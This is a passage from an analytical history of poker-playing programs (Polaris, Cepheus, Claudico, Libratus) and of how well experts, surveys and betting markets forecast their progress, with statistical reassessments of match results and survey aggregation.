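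The rematch took place in July 2008, at the Rio casino in Las Vegas. The big blind was now $1,000, although the money was notional enough that results are best read in big blinds. Seven professionals from a poker coaching website played six sessions that counted, including two online sessions before the event. Each session again had 500 mirrored deals. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* lists these results:

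| Session | Players | Combined result for the humans | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online 1 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | +$25,500 | Humans |
| Online 2 | Grudzien, Hendon | −$120,000 | Polaris |
| Live 1 | Grudzien, Hendon | −$5,000 | Draw |
| Live 2 | McRoberts, Acosta | +$50,000 | Humans |
| Live 3 | Newhouse, Palansky | −$56,000 | Polaris |
| Live 4 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | −$89,500 | Polaris |

Polaris finished $195,000 ahead, or 32.5 mbb/game over 6,000 hands. This was better than the humans had managed the year before, but it is weak evidence that Polaris was the stronger player. Judging by the spread of the six results, the standard error was about 27 mbb/game, and a program exactly as good as its opponents would do this well about one time in seven.

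The count of three wins to two means even less. A side won a session by finishing more than 25 big blinds ahead, and in sessions this short, two equally good sides would differ by that much roughly seven times in ten. The humans won the first online session by 25.5 big blinds, half a big blind over the threshold.

The researchers had prepared Polaris by having it play eight billion hands against itself. It now had a set of strategies, tried to identify each opponent's style, and switched to the strategy it rated best against that style. Michael Bowling, who led the poker group, said that this made it harder for the professionals to compare notes. After the 2007 match, Laak had similarly suggested that the programmers tone down Agent Orange and alternate it at random with Mr. Pink.

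Bowling told Johnson (2008), in *AI Beats Human Poker Champions*, that it would take several rematches "over the next year or so" to convince everyone that machines had passed humans. IJay Palansky, one of the losers, told Boyd (2008), in *Battle of chips*, that he was eager for a rematch. But Alberta held only two of these championships, and people who doubted the 2008 result had to wait for other evidence.

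### No-limit and online play after 2008

Bowling called heads-up limit "the simplest form of poker" in the university's 2008 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table*. He named no-limit and games with more players as the next problems. That December, McManus wrote that people widely assumed Polaris would have almost no chance against top professionals at no-limit. That assumption held for about eight years.

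Programs improved in between. Some time after the rematch, Bowling told *The Economist* that his program could play heads-up no-limit at "a low-level professional level", according to Card Player's *Poker Computer Can Compete as "Low-Level Professional"*. In March 2011 Sandholm said that poker programs "can rival good players, but not the best — yet" (Dance 2011, *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling*). The "yet" suggests he had changed his mind since saying "not in my lifetime".

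In November 2007 Ian Ayres, who wrote *Super Crunchers*, warned that "in the very near future" online poker might become a game that humans had no chance of winning. He argued that programs are cheap to copy, that they randomise better than people do, and that their owners could hide them by hiring humans to enter the moves.

More than three years later, Ayres's forecast had not come true. Billings, by then a consultant to two large poker sites, told Dance that more than 90 percent of the programs playing online were losing money. Some won, and after a player complained, PokerStars found ten of them and returned more than $57,000 to their opponents. Ayres was right about the direction of change, but the software that people could buy for $129 a year was weaker than the best laboratory programs.

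### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

In January 2015 Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that their program Cepheus had "essentially" solved heads-up limit. Bowling and colleagues took their definitions from the computer scientist Victor Allis, who had distinguished three ways to solve a game:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has worked out its value, meaning the result under perfect play.
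- It is weakly solved when they also have a strategy that secures this value from the start of the game.
- It is strongly solved when they have such a strategy for every legal position, including positions that arise only from mistakes.

Strong solutions make little sense in poker, because the value of a position depends on how the players got there. Cepheus provides a weak solution, qualified by the word "essentially" because it falls slightly short of an exact one.

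The 1 mbb/game threshold is based on the standard error of a player's results over a lifetime of play. One hand of heads-up limit has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime of 61 million hands has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 mbb. One time in twenty, a player's average falls at least 1.64 standard errors (about 1.05 mbb) below its true value by chance. An opponent with a true edge of 1 mbb/game, slightly more than Cepheus's exploitability, could therefore still be behind after a lifetime of play.

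Earlier versions of CFR would have taken too long, so the team used a variant called CFR+. In the earlier example of a program learning whether to fold, call or raise, the total regret for raising fell to −5 after two rounds. If the opponent then changes strategy and raising does 4 chips better than the program's current mixture, the total under ordinary CFR rises only to −1, and the program still does not raise. CFR+ does not let a total fall below zero, so the total becomes 4 and the program starts raising at once.

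The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and went through the entire game 1,579 times. Compression reduced the storage it needed from 262 terabytes to less than 11.

Cepheus confirmed some of what professionals believed and contradicted others of their beliefs. They mostly thought the dealer should start a hand by raising or folding and hardly ever by just calling, and Cepheus just calls 0.06% of the time. But as the non-dealer it plays more hands than most people do, and as the dealer it almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, which some strong players did often.

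Nobody seems to have forecast a year for this result. In 2008 Bowling said that a program could play perfectly "given enough computing power", and told Science News, in *The ultimate poker face*, that his group could already get "quite close". In 2011 researchers found a fast way to measure exploitability, which showed that the 2008 Polaris was far from perfect.

### Extrapolating the size of solvable games

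Someone looking for a date in 2015 could have measured how quickly the largest solvable poker game was growing. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, put the starting point in 1997 at 140,000 nodes, and later results extend the series:

| Year | Largest poker game solved | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Small research games | 140,000 nodes |
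| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, a cut-down research game | 3.1 billion nodes; 3.9 million decision points |
| 2012 | A simplified heads-up limit | 38 billion decision points |
| 2015 | Heads-up limit | 13.8 trillion decision points |

The change of unit matters because one decision point covers many nodes that look the same to the player. Some of the early growth also came from representing games more compactly. Gilpin and Sandholm's method could handle only about a million nodes directly, but it solved Rhode Island hold'em by merging strategically identical hands, which loses nothing.

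Even so, the growth was fairly steady. The number of nodes rose about 3.5-fold a year from 1997 to 2005, and the number of decision points rose about 3.7-fold a year from 2005 to 2012. Extending this trend in 2012 would have predicted a solution to heads-up limit in 2016 or 2017, about two years late, so the method worked well for forecasting solutions.

This extrapolation would have been useless for no-limit. According to IEEE Spectrum, the competition version has about 147 orders of magnitude more decision points than limit. The size of solvable games grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2005 to 2015, and at that rate the no-limit game would be solved in about 2240. The 2009 competition game, which has the same stacks in big blinds but fewer chips, would be solved in about 2066, more than 170 years earlier, though it is nearly the same game. Nobody has solved either version, so the extrapolation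 could still be right about solving, but it doesn't predict when a program would beat professionals.

Polaris had already shown that winning could come years before solving. Its successors showed that a program could also move toward an exact solution without playing better. Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of Alberta's older programs and had each of them play a million mirrored deals against Cepheus (all figures are in mbb/game):

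| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

The losses are accurate to within about 3 mbb/game. Hyperborean 2009 was nearly twice as exploitable as the 2008 Polaris but lost no more to Cepheus. Hyperborean's makers had solved the game in separate pieces, which let them distinguish more situations but removed any guarantee about the whole strategy. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 but did no better in play. Neither Cepheus nor a professional tries to expose a particular program's worst flaws.

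Schaeffer forecast in 2007 that Polaris would soon be much stronger. The table also shows that between the two matches its exploitability fell by 15 percent and its loss to Cepheus fell by 4 mbb/game, which is about the size of the measurement error. Cepheus never changes its strategy, though, so the comparison with it would miss whatever Polaris gained from adapting to people.

### Bowling's forecast of 2015

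In May 2015, after four professionals had beaten Sandholm's program Claudico at heads-up no-limit, Bowling told the Los Angeles Times that he expected things to "start rapidly improving" and estimated that mastering no-limit was one to three years away (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*).

"Mastering" is the newspaper's word. Bowling must have meant beating the best players rather than solving the game, because he had said that January that no-limit would probably never be solved. The article was about heads-up play, so the forecast most naturally refers to that game. It covered May 2016 to May 2018, and Libratus won within that period, 20 months after he spoke.

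Bowling's forecast was the most precise dated forecast of the period, and it was correct. But it covered only a short time, and he knew more than most forecasters could. His laboratory was one of the two leading groups in the field, and he later helped build DeepStack, the other program that beat no-limit professionals that winter.

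## The 2015 Claudico match and what people concluded from it

Bowling gave his estimate just after a program had played leading professionals at heads-up no-limit for the first time. Sandholm and two of his doctoral students, Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried, had built the program, Claudico. It played 80,000 hands at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh between 24 April and 8 May 2015 and finished 732,713 chips behind. Carnegie Mellon called this a statistical tie, but the players called it a win.

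### The match

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, which had won the no-limit event at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. But Ganzfried (2015) recalled in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the team had tested its programs only against other programs and had no idea what to expect against people. Walters and Watts (2015) reported in *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* that Sandholm called the match "a 50-50 proposition" beforehand. Doug Polk, whom many players considered the best in the world at this game, thought the humans had an edge but said he did not know what he would be up against.

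The other three players, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, were all ranked in or near the top ten. Ganzfried points out that such rankings are partly opinion, based on who has beaten whom and who refuses to play whom.

Each professional played 20,000 hands with blinds of $50 and $100, and both sides started every hand with $20,000 in chips that had no cash value. The organisers mirrored the deals, so Polk held the cards Claudico held against Les, and Kim and Li formed the other pair. One member of each pair played in public on the casino floor and the other in a back office. The professionals played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often studied the day's hands for several hours afterwards.

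| Player | Mirrored with | Result | bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | Kim | +$529,033 | +26.5 |
| Dong Kim | Li | +$70,491 | +3.5 |
| Doug Polk | Les | +$213,671 | +10.7 |
| Jason Les | Polk | −$80,482 | −4.0 |
| Total | | +$732,713 | +9.2 |

Li and Kim together won 15.0 bb/100, and Polk and Les together won 3.3. These pair results are more reliable than the gap between Li and Kim, which doesn't measure their skill because Li may have had the better side of the deals.

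The casino and Microsoft put up $100,000 in prizes. Each player was guaranteed $10,000, and the top three split the remaining $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the last-placed player, Les. Li finished $609,515 in chips ahead of Les, and the three leads added up to $1,054,641, so Li took 57.8% of the $60,000. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino*, Li received $44,676, Polk $26,734, Kim $18,589 and Les $10,000. The formula rewarded each player for winning more chips, but the payouts did not depend on whether the humans beat Claudico, so all four would have earned the same if each had finished $500,000 in chips lower.

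### A tie or a win?

Spice and Watts (2015) announced the result for the university as a "statistical tie" in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, and Sandholm called it "a tremendous achievement". Polk said at the closing news conference that the match had been fairly close, "but I wouldn't say that's a tie". He told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted the other side would have called it a tie if the program had been ahead.

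The humans finished $732,713 ahead, or 7,327 big blinds. Over 80,000 hands, that is 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly twice what a strong professional usually hopes to win. Burch and colleagues reported that professionals consider such a margin huge, but that it was only on the edge of statistical significance, so luck was hard to rule out.

Ganzfried did not give a standard error, but he gave enough to work one out. He wrote that the win was significant at the 90% level and not at the 95% level. If he used the usual two-sided test, two equally good sides would finish at least this far apart less than one time in ten and more than one time in twenty. Chance produces a gap of more than 1.645 standard errors one time in ten, and of more than 1.96 one time in twenty. The standard error therefore lay between

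9.16 / 1.96 = 4.7 bb/100 and 9.16 / 1.645 = 5.6 bb/100.

The spread of individual hands gives much the same answer. In simulations by Burch and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds a hand, which over 80,000 hands gives a standard error of 13 / √80,000 = 0.046 big blinds a hand, or 4.6 bb/100. The players in Pittsburgh had 200 big blinds each rather than the 100 in the simulations, which made the swings larger, but the mirrored deals made them smaller. An even cruder check is to count the days each side won. The Star-Advertiser reported that the humans won 10 of the 13 days. If each day had been a coin toss, one side or the other would have won at least ten about 9% of the time.

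With a standard error of 5 bb/100, the 95% confidence interval for the humans' true edge runs from about −0.6 to +19 bb/100. The result is "not significant" only because zero is just inside that interval. A human edge of 18 bb/100 fits the result as well as no edge.

Sandholm was therefore right to say in KDKA's *World's Top Poker Players Prevail Over CMU's Computer* that "we cannot conclude for sure that the humans are better". But he had no grounds for calling the match a draw, which would need evidence that the two sides were about equal. Someone who began with no opinion should have ended up about 97% sure that the humans were stronger. This is close to Polk's summary that the humans had "the edge".

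A match of this length would also have missed many real differences. If the humans' true edge had been 5 bb/100, their result would have reached the 95% level only about one time in six. If their true edge had been the 9.16 bb/100 they recorded, their result would have reached that level a little less than half the time.

Sandholm also argued that the $732,713 lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million bet in all. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) and the technology news site Motherboard both repeated the figure. The percentage has no bearing on whether the lead was luck. If the two sides had played ten times as many hands and the humans had won at the same rate, the lead would still have been 0.43% of the money bet, but nearly six standard errors from zero.

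The lead had apparently been significant a week earlier. After 42,100 hands the humans were $626,892 ahead, and Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported that a lead of around $600,000 counted as significant. Their final lead was bigger but not significant, which can happen because the amount that luck can account for grows with the square root of the number of hands. A standard error of 5 bb/100 over the whole match is $400,000, so the humans needed a lead of about $780,000 for significance. After 42,100 hands the standard error was about $290,000, and they needed only about $570,000.

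The organisers had fixed the number of hands in advance, so the final score is the right one to test. Also testing the score at halfway, and accepting a winner either time, raises the chance of declaring a false winner from 5% to about 8%.

Poker players and researchers had often accepted weaker evidence than the Claudico match provided. In February 2015 Kim played a challenge match against another specialist, Nick Frame, and won 13.87 bb/100 over 15,000 hands. Ganzfried calls that a win, but with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the standard error was about 10.6 bb/100, so Kim finished only 1.3 standard errors ahead. The University of Alberta had announced a victory for Polaris in 2008 on a lead of about 1.2 standard errors. After the 2007 match, which the humans won by even less, the university recorded a human win and noted that the difference in skill was not statistically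 significant, a description that would also have suited the Claudico match.

News reports disagreed about the result. Crowe's headline described the humans as cruising to a win, while Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported "a statistical draw". WESA's *First-Ever Computer Versus Human Poker Competition Ends in Statistical Tie* (2015) told listeners that people largely saw the result as a win for artificial intelligence. Later that year Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, described their program as the first to play "at a competitive level" with the best humans at no-limit. The match could neither confirm nor refute that, because the true gap could have been anything from nothing to 19 bb/100.

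A better statistical method could have settled the matter without more play. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues published in December 2016, needs the program's strategy, which Claudico's makers had. If it had worked as well on the match as in their simulations, the standard error would have been about 1.5 bb/100. The lead of 9 bb/100 would then have been about six standard errors, which is clearly significant.

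### The weaknesses the players found

Claudico's makers had computed most of its strategy in advance for a smaller game with about 10¹⁴ situations, in which players could choose only certain bet sizes. When a human bet some other amount, the program had to treat it as one of the sizes it knew. If the nearest smaller and larger sizes are A and B and the actual bet is x, all as fractions of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

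(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, which is 0.2 of the pot. Claudico's nearest sizes are 0 (a check) and 0.25. The formula gives (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6, so one time in six the program responds as if its opponent had checked.

A mistake of this kind affects the program's play in the following rounds, because the pot is no longer the size for which it computed its strategy. In one hand, Claudico had an ace and a four of the same suit against a pair of nines, and had put in about half of its 20,000 chips before any shared cards appeared. Calling would have required another 10,000 chips for a final pot of 40,000, so it made sense with at least a 25% chance of winning. Claudico's chance against the nines was about 33%. But the program had rounded the human's raise down, and it looked up a strategy for a pot to which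 it had contributed only about 7,000 chips. With that contribution, a call needs a 32.5% chance, and Claudico folded.

In another hand, a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's plan. The formula gave a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and the program happened to draw that option. It later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried reviewed the records of both hands with Polk, who agreed that each fold would have been reasonable for the pot size the program was using.

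Polk saw this as Claudico's biggest weakness, and the players exploited it deliberately. Les told Pempus in a Card Player interview later that year that the players had made "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they knew which ones the program handled badly. A person might have noticed and changed tactics, but Claudico did not model its opponents' play, so they could repeat whatever worked.

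Another weakness involved blockers, the players' term for cards in your own hand, which your opponent therefore can't have. If three of the shared cards are spades, anyone holding two more has a flush, which is a very strong hand. The ten remaining spades make 45 possible pairs, but if you hold one of them, your opponent can have only 36. If you hold the ace, your opponent can't have the best flush.

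Claudico mostly ignored this when it chose its bluffs. On the last round it grouped hands by their chance of winning a showdown, so worthless hands with and without a spade went into the same group. The difference matters most for very large bets, and Claudico made some enormous ones, including one of about $19,000 into a pot of about $1,700. Such a bluff loses money unless the opponent folds at least 92% of the time (19,000 / 20,700). The opponent should therefore call only with a few excellent hands, and a call is less likely when the bluffer holds a card from one of those hands.

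The players used the same reasoning in reverse. When Claudico bet as if it had the best flush but Les held the card needed for it, he knew the program couldn't have that hand and called with weaker hands than usual.

Ganzfried and his colleagues noticed the problem too, and partway through the match they stopped the program from making its largest bets in the last round. This may have been a mistake, because Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, according to the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets. Les also thought the huge bets were a good strategy overall, and hard for people to copy because they struggle to bluff with the right frequency.

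Claudico is Latin for "I limp". In poker, limping means calling the big blind instead of raising or folding at the start of a hand. Players had long considered it a mark of weakness, and Ganzfried quotes a popular strategy book that says "Limping is for Losers". Claudico limped with nearly 10% of its hands, and the players' analysis suggested that it profited from them, so limping was probably not one of its weaknesses.

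The humans' win rate also fell during the match, from 14.9 bb/100 over the first 42,100 hands to 2.8 over the rest. Walters and Watts (2015), in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, report Sandholm saying at the halfway point that both sides were improving. Claudico's makers also used a supercomputer to refine its strategy throughout the match. But the drop was 12 bb/100 with a standard error of about 10, so luck could easily have produced it.

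Polk's lead over Claudico fell from $400,368 after a week to $213,671 at the end, and Crowe attributed this to a change in Claudico's strategy. Over the same period Les, who was dealt the cards Claudico held against Polk, cut his deficit from $228,066 to $80,482. His gain of about $148,000 offset most of Polk's loss of about $187,000, so most of the swing probably came from the cards.

### What the players and researchers expected next

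None of the four players is on record as predicting that humans would stay ahead for good. On the opening day Polk told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (*Who's got the upper hand?*) that computers would eventually win, but he hoped to make them "go a few more rounds" first. Les told the Los Angeles Times that the players had wanted at least a first victory because "we know they'll eventually crush us". Li said after the match that artificial intelligence would overtake people "one day", but that what mattered was that humans were on top for now.

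Polk was the most relaxed about the near future. "Right now, it looks pretty safe," he told the Los Angeles Times, pointing at the scoreboard. He was right at the time, but he was also learning other forms of poker in case the programs improved. He had hoped the professionals would win a few more rounds, but they lost the next match, in Pittsburgh.

Claudico's developers were more willing to name a date. On the last day of the match, Ganzfried predicted that the team could build a winning program within a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Spice and Watts also suggested a year, based on a remark by Les, who had seen Tartanian7 play before the match and called the advances made in eight months "huge". Libratus won 20 months later, so Ganzfried was at least roughly right. He may have been exactly right about what was possible, because nobody played a comparable match in the spring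 of 2016.

### What one match can tell a forecaster

The match measured the gap between Claudico and the professionals at one moment, but forecasters also needed to know how fast the gap was closing. Measuring that would have taken at least two matches between programs and professionals. Claudico's developers knew how much it had improved on Tartanian7 against other programs, but nobody could convert that improvement into big blinds won from Polk. The closest thing to a second measurement was Les's remark about the eight months, which was one player's impression.

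The size of the gap was also uncertain. The match was consistent with Claudico being 2 bb/100 behind, which a little more computing time might fix, or 18 bb/100 behind, which might require a new method. In that respect, calling the result a "statistical tie" was more misleading than the players' version, because it encouraged people to treat the smallest plausible gap as the measured one.

Earlier matches suggested that a machine that lost narrowly could return and win quickly. Ganzfried mentions that Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov at chess in 1996 and beat him in 1997, and that Polaris lost in 2007 and won in 2008. These are only two cases, and people remember them because the machine won the second time. Polaris lost its first match by only about 1 bb/100, a ninth of Claudico's margin.

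The most useful evidence was how Claudico lost. Its errors with bet sizes came from the strategy its makers had computed in advance. On the last round of betting, it instead solved the rest of the hand during play, using the true size of the pot. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game, and Les found it hard to play against. A forecaster who read Ganzfried's account in October 2015 could see that solving during play worked well where the program used it, and that the worst mistakes came earlier in the hand. Les told Pempus that he expected the next program to take blockers into account and to be harder to exploit.

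Ganzfried also acknowledged that his solver assumed both players had followed the precomputed strategy before it began solving. Human opponents had no reason to do so, and in some games this assumption leads to a very poor strategy. Researchers had a safer method with a mathematical guarantee, but he had heard from its inventors that it played worse in practice. It was also unclear whether a computer could solve the earlier rounds quickly enough, since many more cards and bets are still to come.

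On this evidence, someone in 2015 could reasonably have guessed that a program would beat top professionals in one year or in five. Brown and Sandholm write that Carnegie Mellon's next program recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand whenever an opponent made a bet it hadn't planned for, so unusual bet sizes no longer caused it to misjudge the pot.

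## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

A year after the Claudico match, a survey asked for predictions about poker from people outside the small group who built poker programs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked machine learning researchers when computers would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. One task was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", an annual series of tournaments in Las Vegas whose main event decides the world champion.

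The combined answer was 3.6 years, or around the start of 2020. Only one of the 32 tasks got a shorter estimate, which was 3 years for beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds.

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in July 2019, so the poker forecast looks about six months too late. But a later analysis of the same answers puts the forecast two years too late. The size of the error also depends on what counts as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

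### What the survey asked

Grace and her colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 replied, most of whom worked at universities. Each person received a random selection of the questions, and 37 received the one about poker.

The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. It put this question in two ways. Some people gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, published a breakdown of the replies about poker:

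| Question | People | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 20 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 and 10 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 3 | 2 to 5 | 0 and 15 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 20 | 5.5 | 4.5 to 10 | 0 and 20 |
| Chance within 10 years | 17 | 70% | 50% to 80% | 0% and 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 17 | 90% | 75% to 99% | 0% and 100% |
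| Chance within 50 years | 17 | 99% | 95% to 100% | 20% and 100% |

At least one respondent thought a program could already play this well in 2016, since they gave zero years even for a 90% chance. At least one other saw no chance of it before 2036.

### From 37 replies to one date

To combine these replies, Grace and her colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the chance that the task would be feasible by any given date. They used gamma curves, which start at zero and rise towards 100%. Each curve is set by two numbers, a scale that stretches it over a longer or shorter time and a shape that determines whether the chance starts rising at once or after a delay. For each person, they used the scale and shape that brought the curve closest to the three answers.

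Among the people who gave chances for fixed years, someone who gave the median answer each time would have said 70% within 10 years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. A gamma curve on which the chance that the milestone is still unmet halves every 5.8 years fits these answers closely, giving 70%, 91% and more than 99%. It reaches 50% after 5.8 years, in early 2022. But the survey never asked this person about any date before 2026, so the 2022 date comes from the shape of the curve as much as from the person's opinion.

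The median answer in the other group was 3 years, or mid-2019, which was almost exactly right if Pluribus settles the question. Grace and her colleagues found that how they framed a question affected the answers throughout the survey. They had no good evidence about which framing produced better forecasts, so they used both.

Finally, the researchers averaged the 37 curves by taking the mean of the 37 probabilities for each future date. This mean reached 50% after 3.6 years.

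### Why a later paper says mid-2021

Zhang and her colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original survey, reported in 2022 that the same respondents had given a 50% chance by mid-2021. They had changed the last step, drawing a single curve from the respondents' median shape and median scale instead of averaging the curves.

Averaging the forecasters' curves can give a different date from taking the median. Suppose the remaining doubt of three forecasters halves every year, every 4 years and every 12 years, respectively. After 3.3 years their chances are 90%, 44% and 17%, so the average curve reaches 50% then. The median method takes the middle forecaster's curve, which reaches 50% after 4 years. The average gets there earlier because the most optimistic forecaster is already at 90% and pulls it up.

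Zhang and colleagues also ran the original method on the 2016 answers as a check, and the two methods gave these dates for poker:

| Method | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the curves | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | Start of 2025 |
| Curve from the median shape and scale | August 2019 | May 2021 | October 2023 |

The original method again gives early 2020, so the change of method explains essentially the whole gap between the two published dates. The average is more spread out because it keeps the views of people at both extremes, which the median method largely ignores. When Pluribus appeared in July 2019, the task had a chance of about 45% in the averaged forecast and just under 25% in the median forecast.

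Zhang and her colleagues had planned to use the original method. They switched because earlier research suggested that the median method was more accurate, and because a few extreme answers affect it less. The poker result counts slightly against that choice, as does the only other task they considered settled, beating professional game testers at every Atari game. A program achieved this in March 2020, while the median method had predicted late 2033 and the average early 2025. Two tasks are too few to show which method is better in general, but they show that the choice of method can move a survey's headline date by years.

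*Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that compares the 2016 forecasts with later events, gives a third date. It lists poker as both expected and achieved in 2019. The expected date equals 2016 plus 3 years, the median forecast of the 20 people who gave dates. The article's forecast dates for history essays, hit songs, bestselling novels, explaining game moves and working out physical laws also match that group's medians, so it seems to leave out the people who gave chances for fixed years, who expected poker to take longer.

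### What would count as winning the World Series

The main event is a no-limit hold'em tournament that costs $10,000 to enter. People play in person, usually nine to a table. Players who lose all their chips are out, the blinds rise as the days pass, and the last player left wins. The format differs in several ways from the matches that programs have played.

Taken literally, the item sets a low standard, because a player doesn't have to be among the best in the world to win a tournament. Chris Moneymaker, an accountant who had qualified through a cheap online event, won in 2003. But even the best players are unlikely to win. More than 6,700 people entered the main event in 2016, so a player with five times the average chance would win less than once in a thousand attempts. "Well enough to win" therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of skill. Some programs were already making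 money from human players online by 2011, and one of them might have won the World Series with enough luck.

The respondents probably took the item to mean playing as well as the best professionals, which is how Grace and her colleagues described their tasks in general. But that doesn't say which kind of poker, and the possible answers are years apart:

- If heads-up no-limit is enough, Libratus settled the item in January 2017, and the forecast of early 2020 was three years too late. The World Series does include a heads-up tournament, but someone who says "win the World Series" almost always means the main event.
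- If the program must beat professionals at a table with several opponents, Pluribus settled it in July 2019. The forecast was then six months too late by the original method and nearly two years too late by the median method.
- If the program must also handle nine players and the rules of a tournament, neither result settles it. Pluribus faced five opponents, and every player began each hand with the same number of chips.

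Tournament rules significantly change poker strategy. In the games Pluribus played, a chip was worth the same whether a player won it or lost it. Tournaments pay a fixed prize for each place, so near the end, doubling your chips adds less to your expected winnings than losing them all takes away. A program trained only to win chips would take too many risks at that stage.

Zhang and her colleagues counted Pluribus as settling the item, which is the most reasonable choice. A main event champion has to beat strong players at tables with many opponents, which Libratus never tried to do. The item requires only a program that plays well enough, so it doesn't matter that no casino would let one play. The objection about tournament rules is stronger, but it concerns how chips convert into prizes more than the hidden information and bluffing that made people think poker was hard.

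However, the survey's definition of "feasible" makes the forecast look worse. A laboratory demonstrated the result in July 2019, so by that definition the task was feasible by July 2018 at the latest. The forecast of early 2020 was at least a year and a half too late, and the forecast of mid-2021 was nearly three years too late. Beating professionals at heads-up no-limit was likewise already feasible at the time of the survey, since Carnegie Mellon did it about eight months later.

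Zhang and her colleagues recognized that nobody can directly observe when a task becomes "feasible", so their 2019 survey asked instead when each task would be "achieved and made public". They left out poker because they thought Pluribus had already achieved that task.

### The same question after Pluribus

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe a much larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. Both this survey and the 2022 one included every task from 2016, whether or not the organisers thought that computers could already do it, and the wording of the poker item did not change.

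Poker was not among the six tasks that the 2023 respondents expected to take more than ten years, so their combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of accomplishing the task by 2033. Pluribus had appeared four years before the survey, and if most respondents had thought it had already accomplished the task, their answers should have been close to zero years.

The average estimate for a 50% chance, leaving out extreme answers, fell by about one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Since nobody can sensibly answer with less than zero years, the 2022 average must have been at least about a year.

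Perhaps many respondents had not heard of Pluribus, or perhaps they thought winning the World Series required something more. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the first is right, machine learning researchers generally do not follow poker closely, and their 2016 forecast deserves less weight. If the second is right, many of the 2016 respondents may also have had a harder task in mind than what Pluribus achieved, in which case their forecast was too early, or at least not as late as it seems.

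### What 37 researchers can show

Few research groups worked on poker, so probably few or none of the 37, who were experts in a neighbouring subject, had built a poker program. Some had probably read about Claudico, or about the computer victory at Go in March 2016, but the survey had no question about what they based their answers on. It therefore provides a date without an argument that anyone could check, whereas Michael Bowling knew which problems remained when he made his estimate of 2015.

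The date is also imprecise because only 20 people said when the chance would reach 50%. If they were a random sample of machine learning researchers, there is about a 96% chance that the median for the whole field lies between their sixth-lowest and sixth-highest answers, both of which are between 2 and 5 years. Another 20 researchers from the same conferences could easily have produced a median of mid-2018 or mid-2021, so the 3-year median was close to the date of Pluribus partly by luck.

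The survey asked for probabilities as well as dates. The typical respondent who gave dates thought there was a 10% chance within one year and a 90% chance within five and a half. Pluribus arrived after a little more than three years, near the middle of that range. Few respondents expected a long wait, and even the more cautious group typically put the chance within ten years at 70%.

An error of six months or even two years is also small for this survey, since the median method's forecast for the Atari games was more than 13 years too late. Overall, though, the same method predicted more progress than occurred. It implied that about four of the tasks Zhang and her colleagues tracked would be done by the start of 2022, but only two were, poker and Atari. That difference was small enough to be due to chance.

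## Betting odds and players' confidence before the 2017 match

In January 2017, betting sites offered odds on a narrower version of the 2016 survey's poker question. Four professionals were to play 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit against Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's successor to Claudico, in a rematch at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. The odds were heavily against Libratus, but it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

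### The odds

On the opening day, 11 January, Spice (2017) reported in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that international betting sites had Libratus as a clear underdog, with odds between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against it. At 4 to 1, a $1 bet on Libratus gains $4 or loses $1, so it breaks even on average if Libratus has a 20% chance of winning. At 5 to 1, the break-even chance is about 17%.

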